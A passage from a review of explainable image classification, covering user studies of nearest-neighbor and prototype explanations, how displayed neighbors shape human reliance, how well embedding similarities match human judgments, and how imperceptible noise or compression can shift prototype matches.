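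A user study in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) was less encouraging. Participants tried to identify artifacts that the researchers had inserted into film reviews. Those who saw only influential training reviews spent the least time and consulted the model least, because most of them gave up early. They had to work out for themselves why each review counted as influential, and the reviews could be long.

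Prototypes narrow the search because they point to part of an image. When Bontempelli and colleagues gave their program the planted squares as forbidden examples, it sometimes learned a prototype for water instead, a natural shortcut that they hadn't listed.

But the highlighted area can be too large to help. *This looks more like that* (2021) describes a ProtoPNet that used a watermark to recognize horses. The network's own highlighting covered the whole photograph because its activation maps have very low resolution. A more detailed method of tracing the prototype's response back to the pixels did pick out the watermark.

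Even people who know what shortcut to look for can miss it. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, 51 people finished a task that asked them to remove prototypes that focused on colored squares. The network had 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers considered 27 of them clear cases. They rejected 20 of the 51 submissions, either for finding no more than two of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes that came from images without squares. Only four people earned the bonus for correcting all the errors within 30 minutes. Some of the rejected participants may have been careless, but the rejections mean that the published averages describe only the more successful participants.

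### Helping people notice

Readers can learn little about the encoder from a row of tagged neighbors if every stored case of that class has a tag, as with the rulers in the lesion example, so they need something to compare the row with. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) describes a tool that shows two sets of related sentences with their labels, so users can look for features associated with one label.

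Newer tools are meant to show people which shortcuts to suspect by combining evidence from many inputs. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tests a method that summarizes heatmaps across images. The researchers put watermarks on varying shares of the zebra photographs in a training set of horses and zebras. The summaries clearly showed the watermark's influence when at least 15% of the zebra photographs were watermarked.

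Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, also use software to name possible shortcuts. Their system extracts the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, and audio-language models describe them. Another language model then lists the concepts that recur, so a person reviews a short list of possible shortcuts instead of interpreting a set of recordings. The reviewer's judgment also needs testing, and the wording of the question affects what the test measures. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers rated how far written reports about a classifier reflected the presence or absence of bias. Because the question mentioned bias, it tested whether people could recognize bias in a report, not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

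Developers could combine evidence from neighbors in a similar way, by checking which properties queries share with their neighbors more often than chance would predict. De Jong and colleagues did this by counting neighbors from the same hospital, which was possible only because their data recorded where each image came from. This kind of count would miss an unrecorded property, such as a blurred background.

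None of these studies showed people neighbors from a retrieval classifier with a planted shortcut, without telling them about the shortcut, and compared their judgments with those of people who saw neighbors from a normal classifier. Such an experiment would need queries both with and without the artifact, because the evidence so far suggests that the choice of query strongly affects what people can learn from the neighbors.

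## How do displayed neighbors change what people believe about a prediction?

People who see neighbors next to a prediction usually want to know whether the label is right, which is a simpler question than whether the model has learned a shortcut. Researchers have studied how the display affects people's ability to predict what the model will do, their ability to tell when it is right, and their trust in it. These effects can differ. Someone might correctly expect a classifier to label a cricket match "baseball" while knowing that the label is wrong, and someone else might trust a system more without getting better at finding its errors.

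*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on decisions made with AI advice, lists trust as a subjective measure, and accuracy and agreement with the system as objective ones. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate gestational age from images with the help of a prototype-based model, and measured trust, reliance and performance separately.

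### Predicting the classifier's answer

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as baseball. Each person saw three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each one. From the second block on, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbors, while the control group still saw only the photographs.

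In the first block, the two groups made 12.0 and 12.3 correct predictions out of 20. By the third, the control group made 12.8 and the group shown neighbors made 14.3. The gain was statistically clear but small in practice. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. The group shown neighbors did better than the control group when most of the neighbors belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did.

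The neighbors also made people's own labels less accurate. Before seeing neighbors, the second group correctly judged whether a photograph was about baseball 98.9% of the time. With neighbors, this fell to 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the control group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of the people who saw neighbors gave the right label, compared with 99% of the control group. Medin and colleagues found that people interpret an ambiguous drawing in light of the drawing beside it, and the neighbors may have had a similar effect. Some people may also have confused the question about the photograph with the question about the classifier.

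In this experiment, a separate classifier made the predictions from the embeddings, so the neighbors did not vote. The neighbors came from a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which can't preserve all the distances between them. Glasgow and colleagues also chose photographs whose neighbors often belonged to the other class, so the shift in people's labels might be smaller with typical neighbors.

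Prototypes can also help people anticipate failures without making them feel more confident. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this result for an agent in a car-racing simulation, from a study with two groups of 25 people.

### Errors that look "less incorrect"

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed people handwritten digits with a neural network's labels. People rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each label was correct. Some saw the digit's three nearest training images, and others saw three unrelated digits. Across two experiments with 349 people, the neighbors made wrong labels seem slightly more acceptable. Wrong labels averaged 1.82 with neighbors and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. Ratings of correct labels did not differ reliably.

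People still recognized the errors as errors. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) say that people in this line of research saw errors as "less incorrect". In one example that suggests why, the network labeled a 6 as "0", and the neighbors were training images of zeros that looked like sixes, so the mistake seemed consistent with the training data.

The neighbors had no reliable effect on people's answers to a trust questionnaire. Trust depended on the error rate, and people who saw a 3% error rate trusted the network more than those who saw 30% or 60%. A study that measured only trust would have missed the neighbors' effect on how people judged individual errors.

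Handwritten digits are easy to check because everyone can read them. Ford and Keane showed 96 people both familiar digits and digits from the Kannada script of southern India, each with three neighbors. Leaving aside neutral ratings, people recognized 77% of the errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada digits. Yet they rated the neighbors shown with errors as no less helpful for Kannada (3.71 out of 5) than for familiar digits (3.49). People can therefore find the display helpful while missing most of the errors. Since everyone saw neighbors, the study can't show whether the neighbors helped or hurt.

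### Belief in wrong predictions with prototypes

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies of 50 people each in *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations. In one task, people saw a bird photograph with a prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
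|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes arranged in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% |

People tended to believe whatever prediction the explanation accompanied, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. But the study had no group without explanations, because without species names that group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the prototypes from a general tendency to agree. With ProtoPNet, people believed correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so its prototypes did carry some useful information. With ProtoTree, the gap was only 3 points.

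A second task reduced people's tendency to agree with the model by showing four candidate predictions at once, each with its own explanation. When the model's prediction was correct, people picked it out 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hides the activation values and groups the prototypes by class, which isn't how many of these networks reach a decision. This matters because prototypes of rival classes also contribute to the scores. But Kim and colleagues simplified the displays after people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelming. A complete display might be more faithful but harder to use.

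People valued explanations even though they used them poorly. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Neighbors compared with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) report the best-known favorable result in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw either a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The table gives the average accuracy of their decisions.

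| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Three neighbors | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, neighbors were significantly more helpful than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did not differ significantly from either heatmap. Neighbors therefore served people at least as well as these two feature attributions, but on dog breeds people did better with no explanation at all. About 67% of the labels in the test were wrong, half of them on images altered to fool the classifier, so a person who rejected every label would have been right that often.

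Neighbors helped people reject a wrong label when the predicted class looked different from the query. In one example, the classifier labeled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbors had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. On the altered dog images, the neighbors often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

The result for dogs was different on unaltered photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted these images by how often each kind occurs in the dataset, people who saw neighbors reached 82.88% accuracy. This was higher than any other group, and higher than the 81.14% from a rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold. Accuracy was also higher with neighbors in a small test with machine learning researchers, where six people who saw neighbors averaged 76.67% and five who saw Grad-CAM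 averaged 68.00%.

There is also favorable evidence from tasks without images. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that when non-experts classified tabular records and short texts in an earlier experiment, examples were the only kind of explanation that improved their overall performance. The comparison group had no AI help, so some of the gain could have come from the AI's advice rather than the examples. But on the tabular task, people who got advice with highlighted features did worse than those with no help, so advice alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The models were a random forest and a simple word-count classifier, neither of which used a deep encoder.

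### Neighbors from a classifier that votes

The 2021 study showed people post hoc neighbors, but a later experiment used a classifier that made its predictions from the neighbors it retrieved. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) took a plain vote among the 20 nearest training images. People saw up to five of these images, all from the winning class, and that class's share of the vote. About 60 people judged each type of display.

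The researchers compared this classifier with CHM-Corr, which starts from the 50 nearest images. CHM-Corr matches patches of the query with patches of each image, ranks the images by their five most similar pairs, and takes a vote among the top 20. Its display puts boxes around the matched patches. The table gives the results for bird species, where half of the predictions were wrong. The 96.3% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

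| Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Neighbors | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Neighbors with matched patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

People who saw plain neighbors accepted more predictions, both correct and wrong, than people who saw no explanation. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions was about 30 percentage points, almost the same as with no explanation. This suggests that the neighbors mainly made people more willing to agree and did little to change how well they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect because each group judged a different classifier's predictions.

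Another group saw CHM-Corr's neighbors without the boxes, which tests the effect of the boxes more cleanly. Their accuracy on birds was 65.7%, significantly below the 69.7% with boxes. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference (77.6% without and 77.2% with). The group with no explanation did best on ImageNet, at 81.6%, and the group with plain neighbors reached 75.8%.

### Why neighbors from one class can't argue against it

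A display limited to the predicted class always carries that class's label, whether the prediction is right or wrong. If the classifier predicts $c$, then

$$P(\text{all shown labels are } c \mid \text{prediction right}) = P(\text{all shown labels are } c \mid \text{prediction wrong}) = 1.$$

When a display shows only neighbors with the predicted label, those labels provide no evidence about whether the prediction is correct. Suppose that of 20 neighbors, eight are labeled Caspian tern, seven elegant tern and five other species. The display shows five of the Caspian terns and none of the other 12 neighbors. The reader may see "40%" beside the pictures but can't compare the query with an elegant tern.

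The pictures can still give a reader reason to doubt the prediction if they look unlike the query, as the lorikeets did. But the search returns the images in the class that are closest to the query, so even when the species is wrong, the reader sees its most similar photographs. A reader who doesn't know that another species looks almost the same has little reason to object.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a display they call probable-class nearest neighbors, which shows one neighbor from each of the five most likely classes. They asked 60 volunteers from their university to accept or reject a classifier's labels for bird photographs. Of these, 33 saw five neighbors from the predicted class, and 27 saw the probable-class display.

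People who saw only the predicted class accepted about 85% of the labels and rejected 22% of the classifier's errors. People who saw several classes accepted about 65% of the labels and rejected 49% of the errors, but they also accepted fewer of the correct labels, 80% instead of 91%. Overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%.

The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong labels grew from 13 to 29 percentage points, so people had become better at telling them apart, not just more cautious. The groups were small, though, and Nguyen and colleagues did not formally check whether participants were paying attention.

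### When over-acceptance costs most

About half of the labels in the *PCNN* test were wrong, while the classifier's error rate on the full test set was only 11.4%. This difference affects which display gives the most accurate decisions. If a classifier is right with probability $p$, and people accept a share $a$ of its correct labels and reject a share $r$ of its errors, their accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r.$$

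If people behaved as they did in the test and the classifier had its actual accuracy of 88.6%, they would make correct decisions about 83% of the time with the predicted-class display (0.886 × 0.910 + 0.114 × 0.223) and about 76% of the time with the several-class display. Accepting every label would be better than either, at 88.6%. By the same formula, the several-class display leads to more accurate decisions than the predicted-class display only when the classifier is less than about 71% accurate.

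Missing an error can be worse than rejecting a correct label, so accuracy isn't always the right goal. At the 11.4% error rate, the several-class display does less total harm if a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a wrongly rejected label. That could easily be true of a missed cancer, but perhaps not of a misnamed bird. People might also become less watchful when errors are rare, and then neither estimate would hold.

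The formula also helps explain why neighbors from the predicted class could hurt on a test full of altered dog images but help on ordinary ones. Accepting more predictions is useful when most labels are right, but it isn't always enough to beat the classifier alone. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen calculated the results of accepting confident bird predictions automatically and leaving the rest to people. With plain neighbors, the combination was 86.66% accurate, compared with 87.40% for the classifier alone.

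### Harm from the display and harm from the metric

The *PCNN* experiment changed which neighbors people saw but kept the classifier and distance formula the same. The 27-point difference in errors caught is therefore evidence of the display's effect, although differences between the two small groups of volunteers may have contributed. Designers can help people catch more of these errors by showing close cases from rival classes, without explaining the encoder.

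A test that isolates the metric is harder to find. The closest is probably the comparison between plain neighbors and CHM-Corr's neighbors without boxes, where people saw the same kind of display but different similarity measures chose the images. People's accuracy was 64.8% with plain neighbors and 65.7% with CHM-Corr's on birds, and 75.8% and 77.6% on ImageNet. But the predictions also differed, and people were asked to judge labels, not to work out what the classifier had treated as similar. They can reject a wrong label without knowing why the classifier chose it. In the blinded study with planted artifacts, training examples did not help people tell a spurious model from a normal one.

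In the skin-lesion example, showing the nearest case from each class would expose the ruler metric's mistake on the harmless-looking lesion, because a reader would see that the lesion looks much more like the benign case than the malignant one. But for the suspicious lesion with a ruler, the lesion metric and the ruler metric could still display the same cases, now A and C.

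## How closely do embedding distances match human judgments of similarity?

A reader who checks a prediction by looking at its neighbors relies on their own sense of which pictures are alike. The neighbors will usually look reasonable if the learned similarity metric ranks pictures much as people do. Otherwise, some will look out of place, and pictures a person would have picked will be missing. Researchers have mostly used photographs of everyday objects to measure how well such metrics agree with human judgments.

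### Ratings and odd-one-out choices

The most direct method is to ask people to rate how similar pairs of items are. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 types. They correlated people's ratings, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 9 (very similar), with similarities from a range of models. For most models, the correlation was strong when they averaged the ratings over pairs of rock types, but only modest for individual pairs of photographs. Most pairs of photographs had only one or two human ratings, so noise in those ratings probably explains part of the difference.

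People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by asking people which of three pictures is least like the other two. The THINGS dataset holds about 4.7 million such choices, covering photographs of 1,854 objects.

To get a prediction from an encoder, researchers compute the similarity of each pair in the triplet. The most similar pair belongs together, and the remaining picture is the predicted odd one out. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, also convert the similarities into probabilities. For pictures $a$, $b$ and $c$,

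$$P(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T) + \exp(S_{ac}/T) + \exp(S_{bc}/T)},$$

where $S_{bc}$ is the similarity of $b$ and $c$. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

Suppose the similarity is 0.7 for a cat and a dog, 0.2 for the cat and a candelabra, and 0.1 for the dog and the candelabra. The cat and dog are the closest pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out. With $T$ = 0.25, its probability of being chosen is 82%, compared with 11% for the dog and 7% for the cat. The choice is harder among a knife, a table and a candelabra. If the similarities are 0.30 for knife and table, 0.32 for knife and candelabra, and 0.35 for table and candelabra, the knife is the odd one out, but its probability is only 37%.

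Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the prediction matches a person's choice. Guessing gives one third. No model can reach 100%, because people disagree about triplets like the knife, table and candelabra. The best accuracy this disagreement allows is called the noise ceiling. Avitan and Golan estimated it from 1,000 triplets that 30 people each judged. They set aside one person's answer, checked whether it matched the most common answer among the other 29, and repeated this for every person and triplet. If 20 of the 30 people choose the candelabra, for example, that triplet contributes 20/30, or about 67%. The average across all triplets was 67.8%, so an accuracy of 50% is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

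The reference figure depends on how researchers define agreement. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) uses the probability that two randomly drawn answers agree. If 30 people split 20, 5 and 5 among three answers, that probability is (2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 50%, even though two-thirds of them gave the same answer.

### Which encoders agree with people

Higher classification accuracy does not bring an encoder's similarities closer to human judgments. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared a wide range of trained networks on THINGS in *Human alignment of neural network representations* and found almost no correlation (0.099) between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy. The network's architecture and number of parameters also made little difference. Roads and Love (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and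 Psychological Embeddings*, using a task closer to neighbor retrieval. People saw a query photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it.

The training objective and training data mattered more. Among the self-supervised encoders in the 2022 comparison, SimCLR matched human judgments better than BarlowTwins did, even though BarlowTwins was more accurate on ImageNet. SimCLR's training pushes non-matching images apart, while BarlowTwins uses only matching ones. Encoders trained on pictures with captions, or on very large and varied collections, generally did best once the researchers adjusted the embeddings to fit human choices. Agreement was good for food and animals but weak for sports equipment and royal objects, especially with encoders trained only on ImageNet.

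Agreement with human judgments can also depend on which layer supplies the embedding. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, a study of how people perceive simple shapes, agreement peaked in the final layer for every convolutional network and in the middle layers for transformers trained on pictures and text.

More recent encoders still differ a lot from people. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) broke down the similarities from each of 162 vision models into 50 components and measured how consistently each component reappeared in the other models. The more widely shared half of each model's components predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, and the more model-specific half 37%. When raters looked at the images that scored highest on a sample of the components, they could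 find no common object or appearance for 78% of the least shared components, compared with 4% of the most shared. Yet the model-specific components contributed about as much to the model's similarities as the shared ones. A large part of what makes two embeddings close may therefore be something people neither use nor recognize.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A single correlation can hide large differences in how models agree with people. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 networks with human data from THINGS. The correlation between human and model similarities was around 0.4 for most supervised and self-supervised networks and 0.5 for CLIP networks, a seemingly small gap.

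They then removed the object names and tried to match each object in the human data with its counterpart in the model, using only the pattern of distances. They matched about 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly with the best CLIP networks, but did no better than chance with self-supervised networks. Some of the self-supervised networks grouped objects into broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, but didn't arrange the objects within a category as people do.

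Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested different levels of similarity directly in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet: three images from different categories, three from the same category, and two from one category with one from another. The table gives the accuracy of several encoders before and after the researchers fine-tuned them to match human judgments. The human figure is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

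| Triplet | People | Encoders before | Encoders after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| All from one category | 65.9% | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% |

An encoder can score above the human figure because it can agree with the majority more consistently than one person does. Two general-purpose Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about the same as or slightly higher than the better encoders before fine-tuning, but well below the fine-tuned encoders.

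Before fine-tuning, all but one of the encoders scored below 58% on triplets of items from the same category. These results are less favorable than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, existing models capture similarity among closely related things, such as dog breeds, and the main problem is with broad relationships.

The three kinds of triplet probably matter to different degrees for a retrieval classifier. A triplet with two images from one class and one from another is close to the comparison that decides a vote, and many encoders already handle it as well as people do. Similarity within a category affects which finches the reader sees. Broad relationships matter most when the store has no close match. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one encoder placed images of lizards close to images of some plants and fruits with similar texture, color or background.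 If the store held few lizards, a lizard query might retrieve a plant.

Agreement can also fail on a single property. Sanders and colleagues reduced each model's similarities for the rocks to eight dimensions and aligned these with eight human dimensions. All the models they analyzed captured lightness well, but the correlation for red–green hue was only 0.009 with ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier, and 0.09 with a CLIP encoder. Reducing the similarities to eight dimensions may hide some of the information, since the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when they allowed ten.

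### Training on human judgments

The simplest way to raise agreement leaves the encoder alone and transforms its output. Each embedding $x$ becomes

$$x' = Wx + b,$$

where training chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ to make people's odd-one-out choices as probable as possible. SigLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and text, went from 44.2% to 61.7% on THINGS with a transformation of this form. The 2025 paper puts the noise ceiling at 66.7%, so the transformation raised SigLIP from about a third of the way between chance and the ceiling to about 85% of the way.

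A transformation that fits human choices can also change most images' nearest neighbors. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) checked whether each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept its nearest neighbor. 12.2% did when the transformation was trained only to fit the choices, apart from a standard penalty on large values in $W$. Performance on other tasks also fell.

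This happens because THINGS triplets are random, so most contain three unrelated objects, and people tend to sort them by broad category. Their choices show that a sparrow is more like a finch than like a hammer, but provide little information about which of two finches is more like the sparrow. A transformation fitted to these choices can discard the details that separate one finch from another and still predict the choices almost as well.

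To keep those details, the 2023 paper adds two terms to the training objective:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - mI \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error on human choices. The second grows when the transformation changes which images are close to each other. The third keeps $W$ near a plain rescaling of the original embedding, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $m$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance among the terms. With all three terms, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbor, and agreement with people was only slightly lower than with the first transformation.

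The new embeddings also improved anomaly detection, which flags a picture as unusual if it is far from its nearest neighbors. So human judgments can help a method that depends on neighbors if the training preserves the fine structure.

The 2025 paper changes the encoders themselves. Its method, called AligNet, works in four steps.

1. The researchers fit a transformation of SigLIP's embeddings to the THINGS choices, including estimates of how uncertain people were. The result serves as a teacher.
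2. They sort ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's embeddings, and build 10 million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher assigns a probability to each possible choice in each triplet.
4. They fine-tune other encoders to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

A model of human judgment, rather than people, labeled the 10 million triplets, so the new encoders inherit that model's mistakes. Even so, the gains carried over to new human data, as the table above shows. The encoders' uncertainty also became more human. On triplets from three different categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. With one labeled example per class, linear classifiers became more accurate in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and dataset, but those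 tests don't measure the effect on a neighbor vote.

### Asymmetry and context

All these methods give each pair of images one fixed similarity, but people's judgments of similarity are less stable. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) reviews Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity is not a distance in a space, because people's judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. For instance, someone may readily agree that an ellipse is like a circle but hesitate to say that a circle is like an ellipse. Cosine similarity and straight-line distance give the same value in both directions.

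In 1986, Robert Nosofsky defended distances by letting the importance of each dimension change with the context. Sanders and colleagues use a version of his model with the distance

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_m w_m\,(x_{im} - x_{jm})^2},$$

where $w_m$ is the attention paid to dimension $m$. Suppose rock A differs from a query by 1 in color and 3 in grain size, and rock B differs by 3 in color and 1 in grain size. With weights of 0.9 for color and 0.1 for grain size, the distances are 1.34 for A and 2.86 for B. If the weights are swapped, so are the distances, and B becomes the nearest neighbor.

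Nosofsky's model also predicts how people classify, using a vote among stored cases. Each stored case counts for $\exp(-c\,d_{ij})$, where $d_{ij}$ is its distance from the case being classified and $c$ is a constant, and a category's probability depends on its share of the total. The Deep Weighted Averaging Classifier uses nearly the same formula. The main difference is that Nosofsky's weights apply to a few dimensions that psychologists can often name, such as lightness or grain size.

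Born and colleagues brought context into the learned metric. They used the judgments that Roads and Love had collected, and treated the query photograph as the context for a triplet of the surrounding ones. In one case the triplet was a dog, a canoe and a cart drawn by a horse. A model without context grouped the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles, and picked the dog as the odd one out. With a deer as the context, people grouped the two pictures that contained animals and picked the canoe. The new model agreed with them. It computes

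$$s_{ij \mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\, \tilde{x}_j,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are transformed embeddings of length 1, and a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. If $A_c$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to cosine similarity. Modeling the context raised odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, and it helped even with encoders that AligNet had already fine-tuned.

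A standard retrieval classifier does not adjust its distance metric to context, although the pictures it displays together can change what a reader notices. A context-dependent metric might match the reader's judgment more closely, but it would add another unexplained learned network.

Another option is to let the user name the respect in which things should be similar, as Goodman's criticism requires. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* describes a metric that takes this as a text prompt. In a video of a cup, overall similarity between frames depended mainly on the camera angle and the sunshine, but a prompt could direct the comparison to the position of the cup's handle. Someone still has to check that the network compared what the prompt specified.

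### A good fit from the wrong model

Avitan and Golan used simulated data to test whether high agreement after a transformation shows that the encoder represents objects as people do. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices from the THINGS dataset, then used one fitted model at a time to generate artificial choices with a realistic amount of disagreement. Because they knew which model had generated each set of choices, they could fit all 20 models to the set and check whether that model predicted new artificial choices best.

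With 4.2 million training triplets, the model that had generated the data fit it best less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, which is still a large experiment, it did so less than half the time. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP was especially often the best fit for data that other models had generated. When the researchers grouped a larger set of 30 models by training objective, the best-fitting model came from the right group only 73.7% of the time.

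The transformation causes much of the problem because it can reshape quite different embeddings until they make similar predictions. Restricting it makes the models easier to tell apart but lowers their agreement with people. The better fit without the restriction may be worth having for someone who only wants sensible neighbors, but it is weak evidence that the original encoder compared images the way people do.

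### What closer agreement gives the reader

An encoder that agrees better with people should more often retrieve neighbors that look right to them. After fine-tuning with AligNet, for example, images of lizards moved closer to those of other animals and away from plants. The encoder's features may also be easier to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that participants could more easily locate and describe the features of models whose broad similarities matched people's. They found no such relationship for agreement on fine perceptual similarity, and they compared only six models.

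Metrics that rely on different features can agree equally well with human judgments, so agreement doesn't explain why a metric matched a particular pair. In the skin-lesion example, A and B are malignant lesions with rulers, and C is a benign lesion without one. A dermatologist would pick C as the odd one out, and the lesion metric and the ruler metric both give the same answer. Both would score perfectly on any number of such triplets. Fitting a transformation doesn't make the metric easier to interpret, either. SigLIP's embeddings have 1,152 numbers, so $W$ adds more than 1.3 million learned values to the computation.

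More plausible neighbors could make some errors harder to catch. In the dog-breed experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people tended to accept a wrong label when the neighbors looked almost identical to the query. Tests on ordinary photographs also don't measure how an encoder behaves on images built to fool it.

Human-like similarity may not suit an expert task. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution in their 2025 paper that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions and may vary between people and cultures, so perfect agreement isn't always desirable. Similarity ratings can also leave out some of what a task requires. To model how people learned to classify rocks, an extended version of Nosofsky's model supplements the eight dimensions derived from similarity ratings with five more that help to tell the rock types apart.

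People without medical training might well group tissue slides by the color of the stain, which often reflects the hospital rather than the disease. An encoder trained on their judgments would agree with people more closely but could retrieve less useful cases for a pathology diagnosis.

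## Can inputs that look different to people be made neighbors for the model?

Yes, an encoder can give close embeddings to pictures that look nothing alike, even if it agrees fairly well with people on ordinary photographs. It can also give distant embeddings to pictures that people can hardly tell apart. Researchers have produced both kinds of mismatch in prototype networks and retrieval classifiers. In some cases the label changed along with the match, and in others only the explanation changed.

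### A condition for readable matches

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can interpret a ProtoPNet only if the network treats two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. Otherwise, the network can produce matches that make no sense to a reader, or rate similar-looking patches as different because it responds to something the reader can't see.

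They reason that ProtoPNet explains a prediction much as a person might, by pointing to the similar heads of two birds. This works between people because the speaker and listener find the heads alike for the same reasons. Without that shared sense of similarity, a reader would have to interpret the embeddings directly, which nobody can do.

A single pair of patches can violate the condition, so it matters how often and how easily violations occur. Meeting the condition is also not enough to support the argument behind it. A network could meet it and still match two skin lesions because both photographs contain rulers, since such photographs look alike to people too.

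### A head prototype that matches a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three encoders (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19) on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in a test photograph. After the researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, the same prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score. The noise changed each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The model still predicted the correct species.

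They measured how often this was possible for two of the encoders, using 200 correctly classified photographs and the five best-matching prototypes for each. Noise could move at least one of the five matches to a different place in 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This measure is generous, because moving one match is enough and the new place doesn't have to be absurd. Still, measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

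### Photographs that look the same but match differently

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and strongly compressed the training photographs of those species. JPEG is a common image format that discards fine detail to save space, and people barely notice the traces it leaves.

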